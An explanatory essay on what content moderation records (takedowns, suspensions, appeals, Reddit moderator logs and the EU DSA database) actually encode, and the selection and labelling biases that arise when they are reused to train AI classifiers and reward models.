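# What Content Moderation Records Encode When They Are Used to Teach AI Systems Values

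## How a moderation decision is made, recorded and reused as a training label

Content moderation means checking what people post online against a set of rules and acting on whatever breaks them. Social networks, discussion forums, newspapers with comment sections and companies that run AI chatbots all do it. The two most familiar actions are the takedown, which removes a single post, comment, image or video, and the suspension, which disables an account temporarily or permanently. Each leaves an enforcement record, which shows what the platform acted on, what it did, which rule it applied and the outcome of any appeal.

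Training an AI model often requires labels, which are answers attached to examples, such as "violating" or "acceptable". Good labels are expensive, and platforms already hold enormous numbers of labels in their moderation records, so AI developers have a reason to want those records. A model trained on them might learn something about human values if the records show what people find unacceptable. Whether they do depends on how the records are made.

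### From publication to final status

Suppose a woman posts a photograph of herself breastfeeding to an online group for new parents, and the platform's policy forbids any image that shows a female nipple. The platform is imaginary, but its procedure follows what real platforms and their observers describe.

The photograph is not reviewed until someone or something flags it. *Content Moderation*, a guide from the project Onlinecensorship.org, lists four ways this can happen: a user reports the post, a government asks for its removal, an automated system picks it out, or a copyright holder files a legal notice. Users who report a post are often asked a series of questions about which rule it breaks, so their guess can end up in the file. Government involvement is harder to trace. Companies sometimes handle official requests under their own rules instead of under the law, and some governments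 employ people to use the ordinary report button, in which case the file may show only a user report. If the photograph is never flagged, it stays up as a never-reviewed post with no decision on record, and visitors cannot tell it apart from a post that a moderator examined and approved.

Suppose an automated system flags a photograph posted in a small parents' group. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) explains that the company's systems may remove a post outright when they are nearly certain of a violation, and otherwise pass it to human reviewers. Meta, Facebook's parent company, ranks the waiting posts by severity, by how fast they are spreading and by how likely they are to break the rules, so the photograph would presumably rank low. Meta says it ranks posts this way partly because, when reviewers spent most of their time on user reports, many of their decisions "weren't that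 useful for improving our enforcement technology". The queue therefore exists partly to produce training data, and the resulting decisions are not a random sample of what people post. Distortions that arise because the recorded cases differ systematically from the rest are called selection effects.

A human reviewer now opens the photograph, although Meta has since begun to hand some of this work to AI. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, each reviewer has a queue of posts, the company routes difficult ones by language and subject, and reviewers can escalate to specialists. Meta may give reviewers extra context for words with a history as racial slurs, which some speakers use as insults and others reclaim. The company gives adult nudity as an example of a case that a reviewer can settle just by looking, though images of breastfeeding can be harder to judge.

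Reviewers apply a policy that goes beyond the rules users can read. Northeastern University's *Content Moderation Techniques* describes extensive internal documentation, as well as unwritten values that employees and executives bring to the work. Blackwell (2025), in *Content Moderation Futures*, describes commercial moderators who go through hundreds of items a day, decide each in seconds and must memorise complex rules that change often. The action taken does not show whether the reviewer hesitated over an item or thought the rule was silly.

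If the platform removed the photograph, it would typically notify the woman, and might suspend her account if she had broken the rule before. It could instead take a lesser measure, such as hiding the photograph from the person who complained or cutting off advertising income. Platforms sometimes take such measures without telling the user. In the European Union, however, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a platform to issue a statement of reasons for each intervention, giving the action, its grounds and the content concerned, and to send a copy to a public database (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025, *The DSA Transparency Database*). If the platform leaves the photograph up, it issues no statement, because it has restricted nothing.

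If the woman does not appeal, the takedown usually stands without a second look. Meta runs an additional check for wrongful removals, known as HIPO, but posts are reviewed there only when capacity allows, according to a case document at CYRILLA, an online library of digital-rights law. A priority score sets the order of review, based on the sensitivity of the topic, the probability of a mistake, the expected number of views and who posted the item. Meta can restore a post because moderators reviewed it and found no violation, or because of a finding by its automated systems, so "restored" does not always mean that a person reversed the decision.

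Suppose she wins and the photograph returns. The record now contains two contrary actions on one post, and researchers often discard such disputed cases. Samory (2021), in *On Positive Moderation Decisions*, a study of Reddit moderation, dropped every comment on which moderators had taken contrasting actions. On some, a human had overruled a bot, and others lay at the boundary of what the community would accept. Dropping them is a sensible way to get clean labels, but it also removes the cases in which people visibly disagreed about the rule.

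### Norm, policy and law

The takedown shows that the photograph broke the platform's policy, as the reviewer understood it. Two other kinds of rule apply to the photograph and lead to different conclusions.

Platforms remove some material, such as child sexual abuse imagery, because it is illegal, but much of what they prohibit is lawful in many places. Their rules are also not necessarily social norms, which are rules of behaviour that most members of a group follow, expect others to follow and think others ought to follow. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives a more exact account in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). A rule is a social norm when enough people know it and prefer to follow it on condition that they expect enough others to comply (an empirical expectation) and believe that enough others expect them to comply, and may penalise them if they don't (a normative expectation).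 Someone who would follow the rule whatever anybody else did or thought has a personal moral conviction instead. Establishing that a norm exists therefore requires evidence of what people expect of each other, which a list of penalties does not contain.

In the parents' group, the law, the platform's policy and the local norm differ. No law in the woman's country forbids the photograph, but the policy does. The members post such pictures freely, expect others to put up with them, and think anyone who complains is in the wrong, so the local norm is against objecting. The platform is punishing something the group protects, so the punishment is not evidence of the group's norm, although in other cases it can be. The policy also does not necessarily express anyone's considered view of breastfeeding. *Content Moderation* points out that platforms have an incentive to write broad prohibitions and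 remove whatever would cost too much to categorise.

### What each action labels

A takedown labels a post, while a suspension labels an account and its history, often after several recorded violations. If the platform suspended the woman for her third photograph, a developer who marked everything she had posted as "violating" would teach a model that her recipes and birthday greetings broke the rules. Some suspensions do not concern content at all. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, reported 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025. Its grounds for enforcement include breaches of its policy on supported regions, which a user can commit by living in an unsupported country.

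An appeal outcome labels an earlier decision. If a photograph's takedown is marked "overturned", the label means that the takedown was reversed on review, not that the public approves of the photograph.

Three measures describe how well a platform enforces its policy. Precision is the share of removed items that truly broke the policy, and recall is the share of all policy-breaking items that the platform removed. Prevalence is the estimated share of content, or of content views, that breaks the policy. Imagine a million posts of which 10,000 break the rules. The platform removes 8,000 posts, and 6,000 of those are real violations. Then:

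- precision = 6,000 / 8,000 = 75%
- recall = 6,000 / 10,000 = 60%
- prevalence before enforcement = 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 1% of posts

Prevalence by views can be quite different from prevalence by posts, since one violating post may reach nobody and another may reach millions. Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) uses the term in this sense, to mean the likelihood that people see violating content. Enforcement records alone aren't enough to calculate precision, recall or prevalence. Someone has to recheck the removals to measure precision, and search posts that nobody acted on to measure recall and prevalence.

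All three also take the policy as given. If the imaginary platform removed exactly the photographs that showed a nipple, it would score 100% on precision and recall under that rule but be wrong every time by the standards of the parents' group.

### What outsiders can obtain

Most enforcement records never leave the company, and the public ones differ in what they omit.

Reddit comes closest to a full log. Volunteer moderators run its communities, called subreddits, and a log keeps 90 days of their actions, with the moderator, the user or content concerned and the reason for each. Normally only the moderators of that subreddit can read the log, but some have invited a bot that publishes it. Samory collected over 4 million actions from these published logs, covering more than 400 subreddits across two years, and matched them with posts and comments from Reddit's own interface and an outside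 archive. The logs include approvals as well as removals, which is rare and valuable. But these subreddits chose to join a scheme whose stated aim was to keep subreddits free of censorship, and there is no particular reason to think they moderate like the rest. Samory shares only the identifiers of the comments, so that users can still delete what they wrote.

The DSA database is far larger but has much less detail about each decision. Trujillo and colleagues analysed 353.12 million statements of reasons that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. The statements cover the grounds for a decision, the type of restriction, the type of content, the timing and the use of automation, but they do not include the post. A researcher can therefore count a platform's removals for nudity but cannot check whether a given image was a breastfeeding photograph. Each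 statement is issued with the restriction, before any appeal.

The DSA requires very large platforms to publish aggregate figures on removals, appeals and automation, and some AI developers publish their own. Anthropic reported 690,000 banned accounts and 35,000 appeals for the first half of 2025, about one appeal for every twenty bans. Such totals are useful for judging the scale of moderation, but nobody can train a model on them.

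### Three routes into training

The best-documented use of enforcement records is to train moderation classifiers, which are models that identify rule-breaking content. Meta states that it uses every reviewer decision to train its technology. The practice dates back to at least 2017, when CNN reported that The New York Times and Jigsaw, a Google sister company, had built a comment-screening tool partly from 16 million moderated comments, and that one of its scores was the likelihood that the newspaper would reject a comment. The labels behind such a score record the newspaper's decisions. Android Authority, a technology news site, found text in version 2024.10.0 of Reddit's Android app describing a harassment model trained on content that enforcement teams had found to break the rules, with moderator actions as a further input.

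A company's raw moderation decisions are not always good enough to train its own classifiers. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for three Meta enforcement tasks. The model receives an instruction, the policy text and the content, and estimates the probability of a violation. The operator then sets a threshold above which the post counts as violating; raising it generally increases precision and lowers recall. The content came from production data, but the labelling was slower than in a moderation queue. Policy staff label a few hundred examples to fix the standard, then train expert reviewers for a couple of months. Those reviewers then produce a few hundred labels a week, often with several rounds of correction. With reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, a few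 hundred examples often matched or beat conventional training on tens of thousands. If this holds elsewhere, developers may come to prefer a small set of careful labels to a huge log of hurried decisions.

Classifiers also write to the logs that later classifiers may learn from. Samory identified 438 bot accounts among the moderators in the Reddit data. Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) describes an optional tool, tested in over 700 communities, that checks posts against the intent of a subreddit's rules and can remove them automatically if moderators allow it.

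Developers choose what to leave out of the huge body of text that a general language model first learns from. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open collection of three trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), is unusually specific about what was left out. For its Reddit portion, the compilers discarded posts that moderators had removed, posts that authors had deleted or marked "over 18", and everything from 26,123 banned or sexually explicit subreddits. A ban on a community therefore became a label on every post in it, whatever the post contained. The compilers listed the rule under quality filtering, next to minimum length and minimum votes, and made no claim that it taught values. A model trained on the result has less text of the excluded kind to learn from, but does not learn that the missing text was wrong.

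The third route would matter most for an AI system's values. A reward model scores another model's outputs during training and so shapes its behaviour. The nearest documented case uses Wikipedia. For *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Anthropic researchers found edits that reverted "suspected vandalism" and paired the page section before the revert with the section after it, labelling the restored version as better. This gave 1.4 million training pairs. The model gives each text a score *r*, and training reduces the loss

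log(1 + e^(*r*_bad − *r*_good)),

which shrinks as the restored text outscores the vandalised one. Vandalism here included misleading, false and irrelevant edits, so the pairs had at least as much to do with accuracy as with offence. They made up about a sixth of a mixture that otherwise came from votes on Reddit and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

This preliminary stage was meant to help the model learn more from a small number of human judgements later. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used the same kind of preliminary training, then trained the reward models on comparisons in which paid workers chose the more helpful or the more harmful of two AI responses. Moderation decisions may have helped prepare the reward models, but the models learned what to prefer directly from the workers' choices. Their scores then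 became the reward for Anthropic's assistant.

AI developers also have their own enforcement records. Anthropic lists user inputs and outputs flagged for breaking its Usage Policy among its sources of training data. An archived version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* names one purpose for them, training models for the company's Trust and Safety team, a use that belongs with classifier training. The listing does not show whether the flagged data also affects how the general assistant behaves. None of these cases is public evidence that a developer has used a social network's takedowns directly as rewards for a general-purpose model. Developers disclose little about their reward data, so the lack of a documented example is weak evidence that nobody has tried it.

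## When punishments reveal a norm and when they reveal the enforcer

Anyone who hopes to teach an AI system values from takedowns assumes that punishments show what a group disapproves of. People constantly rely on the same assumption, as when a new employee learns an unwritten office rule by hearing the boss tell a colleague off for microwaving fish. Researchers have built formal models of this kind of learning with explicit assumptions, so we can check which assumptions hold on a platform.

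### Learning a group's rules from its punishments

Much of the case for having AI systems learn this way comes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Their *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares an AI system's instructions to a contract, which never covers every situation. People fill the gaps by predicting what the community around them would penalise. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to do the same, by giving negative weight to actions the community treats as punishable. They regard this as different from learning what individuals prefer, since a norm is a durable pattern in a group.

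Watching a group is a better way to learn its rules than reading them, because the rules a group enforces can differ from the ones it announces, and many groups announce none. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men smoke the feathers of their arrows, keep the arrows warm and use only dark feathers. They also carry far more arrows than they need. Over nine foraging trips, ethnographers counted 402 arrows, and the men used nine of them. An AI system that judged these habits only by whether they help an arrow fly would drop most of them. The evidence that they are rules is that the others mock the one man who makes overlong arrows with bright feathers, and he doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

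Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call such rules "silly rules", meaning that breaking them has no direct effect on anyone's welfare, and they simulated groups of 100 agents to see what purpose the rules might serve. The agents know all the rules from the start but don't know how many others will punish a violation. Each encounter governed by a silly rule gives them a low-stakes chance to find out. As long as following and enforcing the silly rules was only a small burden, groups with many of them held together better after a false alarm about enforcement and broke up faster when the punishers really had gone. So even in a model designed to show the value of punishment, members learn from it about the enforcers, and they learn about the group only because the group does its own enforcing.

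Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that start with no norm. In one of their games, sixteen agents share a field of red, green and blue berries. Half get the most reward from red berries and the other half from green, while no agent gets the most from blue. A colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so everyone gains if the group settles on one, but each agent has an incentive to eat rather than plant. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and can turn grey when it eats, which makes agents that eat without planting easy to spot. Agents can also "zap" a neighbour, which freezes it for a while. A second zap soon after takes away ten points.

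Whenever one agent has another within range, the game records an opportunity to punish. A zap counts as disapproval (*z* = 1), and holding fire counts as approval (*z* = 0). Every agent receives the full list of these events and uses it to train a private classifier Ψ, which looks at the scene *c* just before each decision and estimates the probability of disapproval. Training reduces the loss

−(1/*M*) Σ [*z* log Ψ(*c*) + (1 − *z*) log(1 − Ψ(*c*))]

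over the *M* recorded opportunities. The agent then earns a bonus for zapping when its classifier expects the group to disapprove, and in the main experiments pays a penalty twice as large for zapping when it doesn't.

This was enough to produce norms. Over 20 runs, groups of these agents covered on average more than half the field in one colour and earned more in total than ordinary learning agents, even after subtracting what they lost to punishment. They didn't punish any less, so the gain came from what they punished. In a second game, about cleaning up pollution, agents that learned only from sanctions they had witnessed themselves beat the ordinary agents but did worse than those with the public record. A moderation log closely resembles the databases of sanctions that Vinitsky and colleagues imagine, from which, for instance, a self-driving car could learn local driving customs.

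Platform moderation resembles the berry game only in part. In the game, everyone sees every sanction, and any member can issue one. The record also includes the occasions when an agent could have punished and chose not to, and this is the condition that platforms fail most badly. Choosing not to punish is evidence of approval only because the agent was there and able to punish. When no moderator has reviewed a post, the fact that it stayed up is much weaker evidence. Users who saw the post and didn't report it had a kind of opportunity to object, but public moderation records don't list them.

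Even inside the game, agents also zap each other to get at berries, and the classifier counts those zaps as disapproval. A moderation log might similarly count a user's report as disapproval when the user filed it to silence a rival. Punishments also become scarce when everyone follows a norm, and once a behaviour dies out, the classifier gets no new examples of it. When Vinitsky and colleagues let the classifier keep learning throughout training, the group's early gains decayed. They couldn't establish why, but one possibility is that the agents forgot how to judge behaviour that no longer occurred.

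If the agents happen to plant blue berries early on and punish those who don't, the group can settle on blue even though every member would be better off with red or green. An observer who read the sanctions correctly would learn the norm but still be wrong about what the agents want.

### Punishments that fall on somebody else

A moderation record consists of punishments that other people received, and language models have so far been poor at learning from those. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed models as newcomers in simulated cafés, shops and post offices, each with an arbitrary hidden rule, such as which door to leave by or what shape the queue should take. The newcomer watched and took part for 200 steps. A red X immediately appeared on every agent that broke the rule and on nobody else, so enforcement had 100% precision and recall.

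In later test episodes, the best model, Claude Opus 5, finished its task without breaking the rule 55.3% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 44.0% of the time, but 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule, so its main difficulty was working out the rule. The models' stated beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol kept believing in a false rule while other agents broke it 173 times without penalty. Human participants, by contrast, reported relying mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

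Real sanctions are usually less clear than a red X. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading the Room* that sanctions often don't show which rule someone broke, and that online communities frequently remove posts without explaining why. In their experiment, a newcomer had to discover a rule, such as including a certain symbol in every message, before other agents would share their reasoning on exam questions. When individual agents also had quirks that nobody enforced, newcomers copied the quirks along with the rule, and kept copying them even when this used up a strict word limit.

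Platform logs have an advantage here because they often name the rule the moderator applied. Both experiments mainly tested models that read the evidence as they went along, rather than models trained on millions of labels. Li and colleagues did fine-tune a small model on related tasks. Its success on unfamiliar rules rose from 0% to at most 13.7%, and it became no more responsive to what happened to others.

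### The official-statistics objection

Sociologists recognised the problem of the enforcer long before there were online platforms. In *A Note on the Uses of Official Statistics* (1963), John Kitsuse and Aaron Cicourel objected to treating official counts of deviance as counts of deviant behaviour. According to *Kitsuse and Cicourel Official Statistics*, a set of course notes on the article, they distinguished the processes that produce behaviour from the processes that produce rates. Whatever led someone to steal, the theft gets into the statistics because somebody noticed it, called the police and persuaded an officer to write it down. On this view, a crime rate is an index of what an organisation does. An encyclopedia entry on *ethnostatistics*, the study of how people produce statistics, describes the two sociologists as reading crime figures as displays of the agencies' own work.

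The sociologist Robert Merton had already criticised official figures for their layers of error and for measuring the wrong variables. Kitsuse and Cicourel thought he had missed the main problem, which was that people define deviance differently, and that more careful record-keeping would not solve it.

Much of this also applies to platforms, and the case against platform figures is stronger in one respect. Police forces mostly enforce laws that a legislature wrote, whereas a platform writes its own rules, decides where to look for violations and compiles the figures. If a company introduced a new system to detect nudity, its nudity removals would probably rise the next quarter even if what users posted had not changed.

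The analogy is weaker in other respects. An unreported burglary leaves no file for a researcher to find, but posts that were never reviewed are usually still on the server, where the company can sample them to estimate what enforcement missed. Members also help police their own community by filing reports and, on Reddit, by serving as volunteer moderators. That makes Reddit more like the berry game, although only a few members have moderators' special powers.

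Enforcement rates reflect how users behave as well as how the organisation enforces its rules, so the most radical reading, that they reflect only the organisation, goes too far. Suppose a platform kept its rules, detection systems and staffing fixed, and removals for a particular slur doubled. The most likely explanation would be that people were using the slur more. In practice, it is hard to separate the effects of behaviour from those of enforcement.

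### The record as a product

For a post with given features, such as its wording, language and audience:

chance of removal = chance of review × chance of a "violating" judgement once reviewed

Review here includes a check by any automated system that can remove posts. A post with a 10% chance of review and a 90% chance of condemnation if reviewed has a 9% chance of removal. So does a post with a 90% chance of review and a 10% chance of condemnation if reviewed. The first is rarely removed because it is posted where few reviewers look, even though nearly all of them would condemn it. The second is closely watched but rarely removed because most reviewers find it harmless.

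To tell the effects of a norm from those of its enforcer, a researcher needs records of reviews that ended in approval as well as those that ended in removal. With both, the researcher can estimate how likely a reviewed post is to be judged "violating", though reviewed posts are seldom a fair sample of the rest. Automation makes the two effects harder to separate. A system that scores every post reviews everything, so its failures to detect violations lower the chance of a "violating" judgement rather than the chance of review.

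The local norm doesn't appear in the formula. It affects removals only as far as the policy, the reviewers or the users who file reports follow it. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) makes a related argument that, in training generally, following the rule and doing what is rewarded produce the same behavior wherever someone would notice a deviation. It adds that neither rewards nor examples carry information about conduct that nobody notices. If so, a model could learn perfectly which posts get removed without learning the norm. This argument is conceptual and hasn't been tested on takedown data.

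### What the statistical corrections assume

The missing judgements on unreviewed posts are an example of what statisticians call selective labels. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem at a small lender, which knew whether borrowers had repaid only for the loans its officers had approved. D'Amour could therefore check an AI system's decision to refuse one of those borrowers, but not its decision to lend to someone the officers had turned away. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*, with the example that a judge who denies bail never learns whether the defendant would have returned to court.

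Without further assumptions, the data give only a range for the share of posts that break the policy. Suppose a platform reviews 5% of its posts and finds that a fifth of those break the policy. Then between 1% and 96% of all posts break it, depending on the unreviewed 95%. The true share is surely nearer 1%, but the log alone isn't enough to show it.

The usual way to narrow the range is to give extra weight to reviewed posts of kinds the platform rarely reviews. This works if the data record everything that influenced both the choice of posts and the verdict, and if every kind of post had some chance of review. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for biased samples often fail under selective labels even when the data record every relevant factor. This might happen with posts in a language that none of the reviewers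 can read, because there are no reviewed examples to give extra weight to. The paper's remedy treats consistency among human experts as a sign that they are correct, but consistency among a platform's reviewers may show only that the company trained them well.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use disagreement among judges instead. Their method, contraction, starts with the most lenient judge, who released the most defendants and so left the most outcomes to observe. It then estimates how many failures would remain if an algorithm had also detained the riskiest of those defendants. The comparison is fair if the judges saw similar cases. Meta's reviewers don't, because it routes difficult posts to them by language and subject. And where a single ranking system decides what anyone reviews, there is no lenient decision-maker to start from.

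Many developers have even less to work with: a pile of removed posts, and everything else. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, solved a version of this for a protein database, which listed proteins of a certain type but never listed proteins that were not of that type. Applied to moderation, their result is

P(violates | *x*) = P(removed | *x*) / *c*

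where *x* is the post and *c* is the chance that the platform removes a violating post, in other words its recall. One trains a classifier to tell removed posts from all the others, then divides its output by *c*. Elkan and Noto also found a way to estimate *c* without outside help. A removed post is certainly violating, so an accurate classifier should give it a score of exactly *c*, and averaging the scores of removed posts kept out of training gives the estimate. In a test with artificial data where the true value was 0.2, they got 0.1928 from just 20 such examples.

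The method assumes that every removed post breaks the policy and that every violating post has the same chance of removal, whatever it contains. Elkan and Noto call the second assumption "selected completely at random". Neither assumption holds, because platforms wrongly remove some posts and Meta deliberately reviews severe and fast-spreading posts first.

*A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* covers a weaker assumption, under which the chance of getting a label may depend on the features of the case. In the survey's example, a sick person's chance of seeing a doctor depends on their symptoms and finances. One then divides by the chance for that kind of case, called the propensity score, instead of by a single constant. For moderation, this requires knowing the platform's recall for each kind of post, which nobody can estimate from the removals without a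 further assumption. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* offers an assumption that it describes as less restrictive than earlier ones, but it is still an assumption about how the labels arose.

### Two communities with the same norm

The figures below are invented, although real enforcement does differ between languages. Two language communities on one platform each publish a million posts, and 20,000 posts in each community break the policy. In both communities, most users object to 16,000 of the violating posts and accept the other 4,000. For simplicity, the example assumes that they object to nothing else and that the platform is no more likely to remove a violating post they object to than one they accept.

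| | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the policy | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Recall | 52% | 20% |
| Violating posts removed | 10,400 | 4,000 |
| Precision | 95% | 70% |
| All posts removed | 10,947 | 5,714 |
| Removal rate | 1.09% | 0.57% |
| Removed posts that most users object to | 8,320 | 3,200 |
| Removals that match the norm | 76% | 56% |

Community B's removal rate makes it look about twice as tolerant as community A, though their norms are identical. This can happen even if reviewers are no more lenient in B. If they recognise 80% of the violating posts they open in each language, the whole gap in recall comes from the share they open, which is 65% in A and 25% in B.

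Removals correctly identify posts that violate the norm 76% of the time in A and 56% in B. About 99% of the posts left up are acceptable to users in either community, because nearly all posts are acceptable to begin with. Of the 16,000 posts that users in B object to, 12,800 stay up, and a developer who treated everything left up as "acceptable" would mislabel all 12,800.

Elkan and Noto's correction doesn't fix the comparison. Dividing both removal rates by a single constant leaves A's at nearly twice B's. Dividing each by its own recall gives 2.1% for A and 2.9% for B, which makes B look worse behaved because the correction scales up its many wrongful removals along with its correct ones. Multiplying by precision as well brings both to the true figure of 2%, but measuring precision and recall requires an audit of removed and unremoved posts in each language. The 2% is also still the rate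 of policy violations. Users object to only 1.6% of posts, and finding that out requires asking them.

More detailed data can even make matters worse when the label is a biased stand-in for the thing of interest, as arrests are for crime. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler et al., 2024) makes this argument against the common view that extra information never hurts a prediction because an algorithm will ignore whatever is useless. In the example, the language of a post helps a great deal in predicting removal but doesn't help predict whether users object. A model that knows the language will therefore predict removals better, but it will also learn to treat the same insult as more acceptable in B. Withholding the language from a model that reads the text is hardly possible, since the words reveal it.

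## What moderation logs show about removed, approved and unreviewed posts

Moderators' removals reflect norms, including many that nobody has written down. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) identified such norms from 2.8 million comments that moderators removed from 100 subreddits between May 2016 and March 2017. Reddit hides the text of removed comments, so the researchers saved comments as they appeared and checked a day later which ones moderators had removed. They discarded more than a million replies to removed comments, because moderators often remove everything beneath an offending comment, whether or not the replies broke a rule.

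For each subreddit, the researchers trained a classifier on its removed comments and an equal number that had stayed up. They then ran every removed comment through all 100 classifiers to estimate which other subreddits would have removed it too. When at least 96 classifiers predicted removal, they took the comment to break a "macro" norm, which nearly the whole site shares. They also grouped subreddits whose classifiers made similar predictions. They used comments that only one group would remove to identify "meso" norms, and comments that only one subreddit would remove to identify "micro" norms. Finally, three people read sample comments and described the norm that each set seemed to break.

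This produced 8 macro, 21 meso and 15 micro norms. The macro norms include bans on racist, homophobic and misogynistic slurs, personal attacks and pornographic links. Moderators in one group of 22 subreddits, including r/science and r/AskHistorians, remove jokes and personal reactions, and those in a group of 18 remove comments that only express thanks. Moderators of r/askscience don't tolerate high-school science theories. Most of the norms did not appear in the subreddits' published rules, which supports Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' view that watching a group enforce its rules is more informative than reading them.

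Local norms make it hard to pool records from many communities. "Thank you so much for sharing this" breaks a norm in some subreddits and is ordinary politeness in most others. A model can't learn both rules unless its input identifies the subreddit each comment came from.

The evidence for the macro norms is also weaker than it seems, because it comes from agreement between classifiers rather than moderators. The classifiers' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 71.4% on evenly split data. The three readers could not identify a norm for 32 of the 100 sets of comments, and some of the names they agreed on are doubtful. For example, they put a comment that begins "maybe that is how you interpreted it" under a norm against excessive hedging. Another macro norm is against opposing views on Donald Trump, which means pro-Trump comments in some subreddits and anti-Trump comments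 in others. The moderators of these subreddits may have only a dislike of derailed conversations in common.

Chandrasekharan and colleagues define norms as the themes that emerge from removals. This is a deeper limitation because their method can't identify rules that moderators enforce but members reject, and it misses norms that nobody breaks. They have good evidence that removals follow consistent patterns that differ between communities, but they assume that members endorse those patterns. That assumption is reasonable for slurs and personal attacks.

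In *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*, Chandrasekharan and Gilbert (2019) published over two million of the removed comments as training data for moderation tools and labelled about 40,000 of them with the macro norm they broke. (They give the threshold for a macro norm as 85 classifiers instead of 96, but list the same eight norms.) They assigned the labels using a statistical model of word patterns, which picked the 5,000 comments that best fitted each norm. The moderators' own reasons for removing them were not available.

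### Removals for reasons other than content

A removal may have nothing to do with what the user wrote. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) counts 11.8 million explanations that Reddit moderators and their bots gave for removals. Bots gave 10.2 million of them, and 5.6 million of those cited a problem with the user's account, presumably that it was too new or its reputation score was too low. Another 1.8 million concerned formatting or structure. About 50,000 of the bots' explanations (0.5%) cited harmful or illegal content, compared with about 4% of explanations from moderators who used their personal accounts.

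These counts include only removals that someone or something explained. Bots probably explain formatting errors more readily than moderators explain removing racial slurs, so harmful content may make up a larger share of all removals than of explained ones. Still, a developer who treated every explained removal as a sign of moral disapproval would mostly teach a model about accounts and formatting.

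Bulk actions also add entries that don't reflect a judgement on a particular comment. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, studied 4.3 million approvals and removals over five years in 24 subreddits, using the same kind of published log as Samory. Almost 40% of the comments were in the log because moderators had put the whole conversation under review. Moderators sometimes remove all the comments in a thread and later restore them together, and even these approvals are weak evidence about any one comment. Only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments came with a reason that the researchers could interpret, so a developer often can't filter out the uninformative entries.

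### Why "still online" does not mean "acceptable"

A moderation classifier needs examples of acceptable posts as well as violating ones, and developers usually use posts that are still online as the acceptable ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (Park, Seering and Bernstein, 2022) estimated how many of those break the rules in 97 popular subreddits, using the eight macro norms as the standard. Classifiers tuned to miss almost no violations flagged comments, and human annotators checked a sample of them. About 6% of the comments left up in 2016–17 and 4% of those left up in December 2020 broke at least one norm. Moderators had removed about one in twenty violating comments in the first period and one in ten in the second.

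Recall also varied by type of violation. Moderators were most likely to remove pornography and bigotry, and least likely to remove inflammatory political claims and misogynistic or vulgar comments. A correction that assumes the same recall for every type, such as Elkan and Noto's, would therefore underestimate how common misogyny is.

Park and colleagues can't tell how many of the surviving violations the moderators missed and how many they saw and tolerated. Some subreddits deliberately permit vulgar or sexual comments, but the annotators applied one standard everywhere. This matters to developers because "acceptable" is the wrong label for a violation that moderators missed but may be right for a comment that the community tolerates.

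For many purposes, a developer could tolerate 4% to 6% of the "acceptable" examples being wrong, but a bigger problem is that the others are too easy. Samory could show this because the Reddit logs record approvals. The study covered 49 English-language subreddits, each with at least 100 approvals and 100 removals, and compared samples of approved, removed and never-reviewed comments within each.

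Approved comments resembled removed ones in tone. Their toxicity scores, from a Jigsaw tool, fell between those of removed and never-reviewed comments, but closer to those of removed comments. The same was true of anger, swearing, sexual references and the word "you", which is common in accusations. Yet approved comments also had the highest user scores of the three groups, so readers evidently liked many of them. The pattern in content was less consistent, but in two thirds of the subreddits, approved comments had closer matches in meaning among never-reviewed comments than among removed ones.

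The resemblance in tone makes sense given how comments reach a moderator. Users report heated comments or filters catch them, and some turn out to be acceptable sarcasm, arguments about race and gender, or complaints about the moderators. Comments that were never reviewed are mostly harmless remarks that nobody had reason to object to.

Samory then trained simple classifiers that used only the words in a comment. Some were trained on removed and never-reviewed comments, as is usual, and others on removed and approved comments. The table shows their median accuracy on balanced test sets, where guessing would score 50%.

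| Training data | Tested on removed vs never-reviewed | Tested on removed vs approved |
|---|---|---|
| Removed and never-reviewed comments | 74% | 58% |
| Removed and approved comments | 60% | 66% |

The usual method scores a respectable 74%, but only 58% on the comments that moderators actually had to decide about. It recognised only 46% of approved comments, slightly worse than chance, so as an automatic moderator it would have removed more than half of what human moderators chose to keep.

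This is the selective labels problem. A classifier trained to distinguish removed comments from never-reviewed ones can do well by learning only what gets a comment reviewed. Swearing attracts attention, so the classifier predicts removal for comments that contain swearing, including those that moderators read and approved. If it is trained to distinguish removed comments from approved ones, all of which moderators have reviewed, it has to learn what they objected to.

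Samory's analysis of the errors fits this explanation. The classifiers tended to misclassify approved comments that contained toxic language, swearing or accusations, and did better on comments approved by a bot. But these features accounted for only a small part of the errors.

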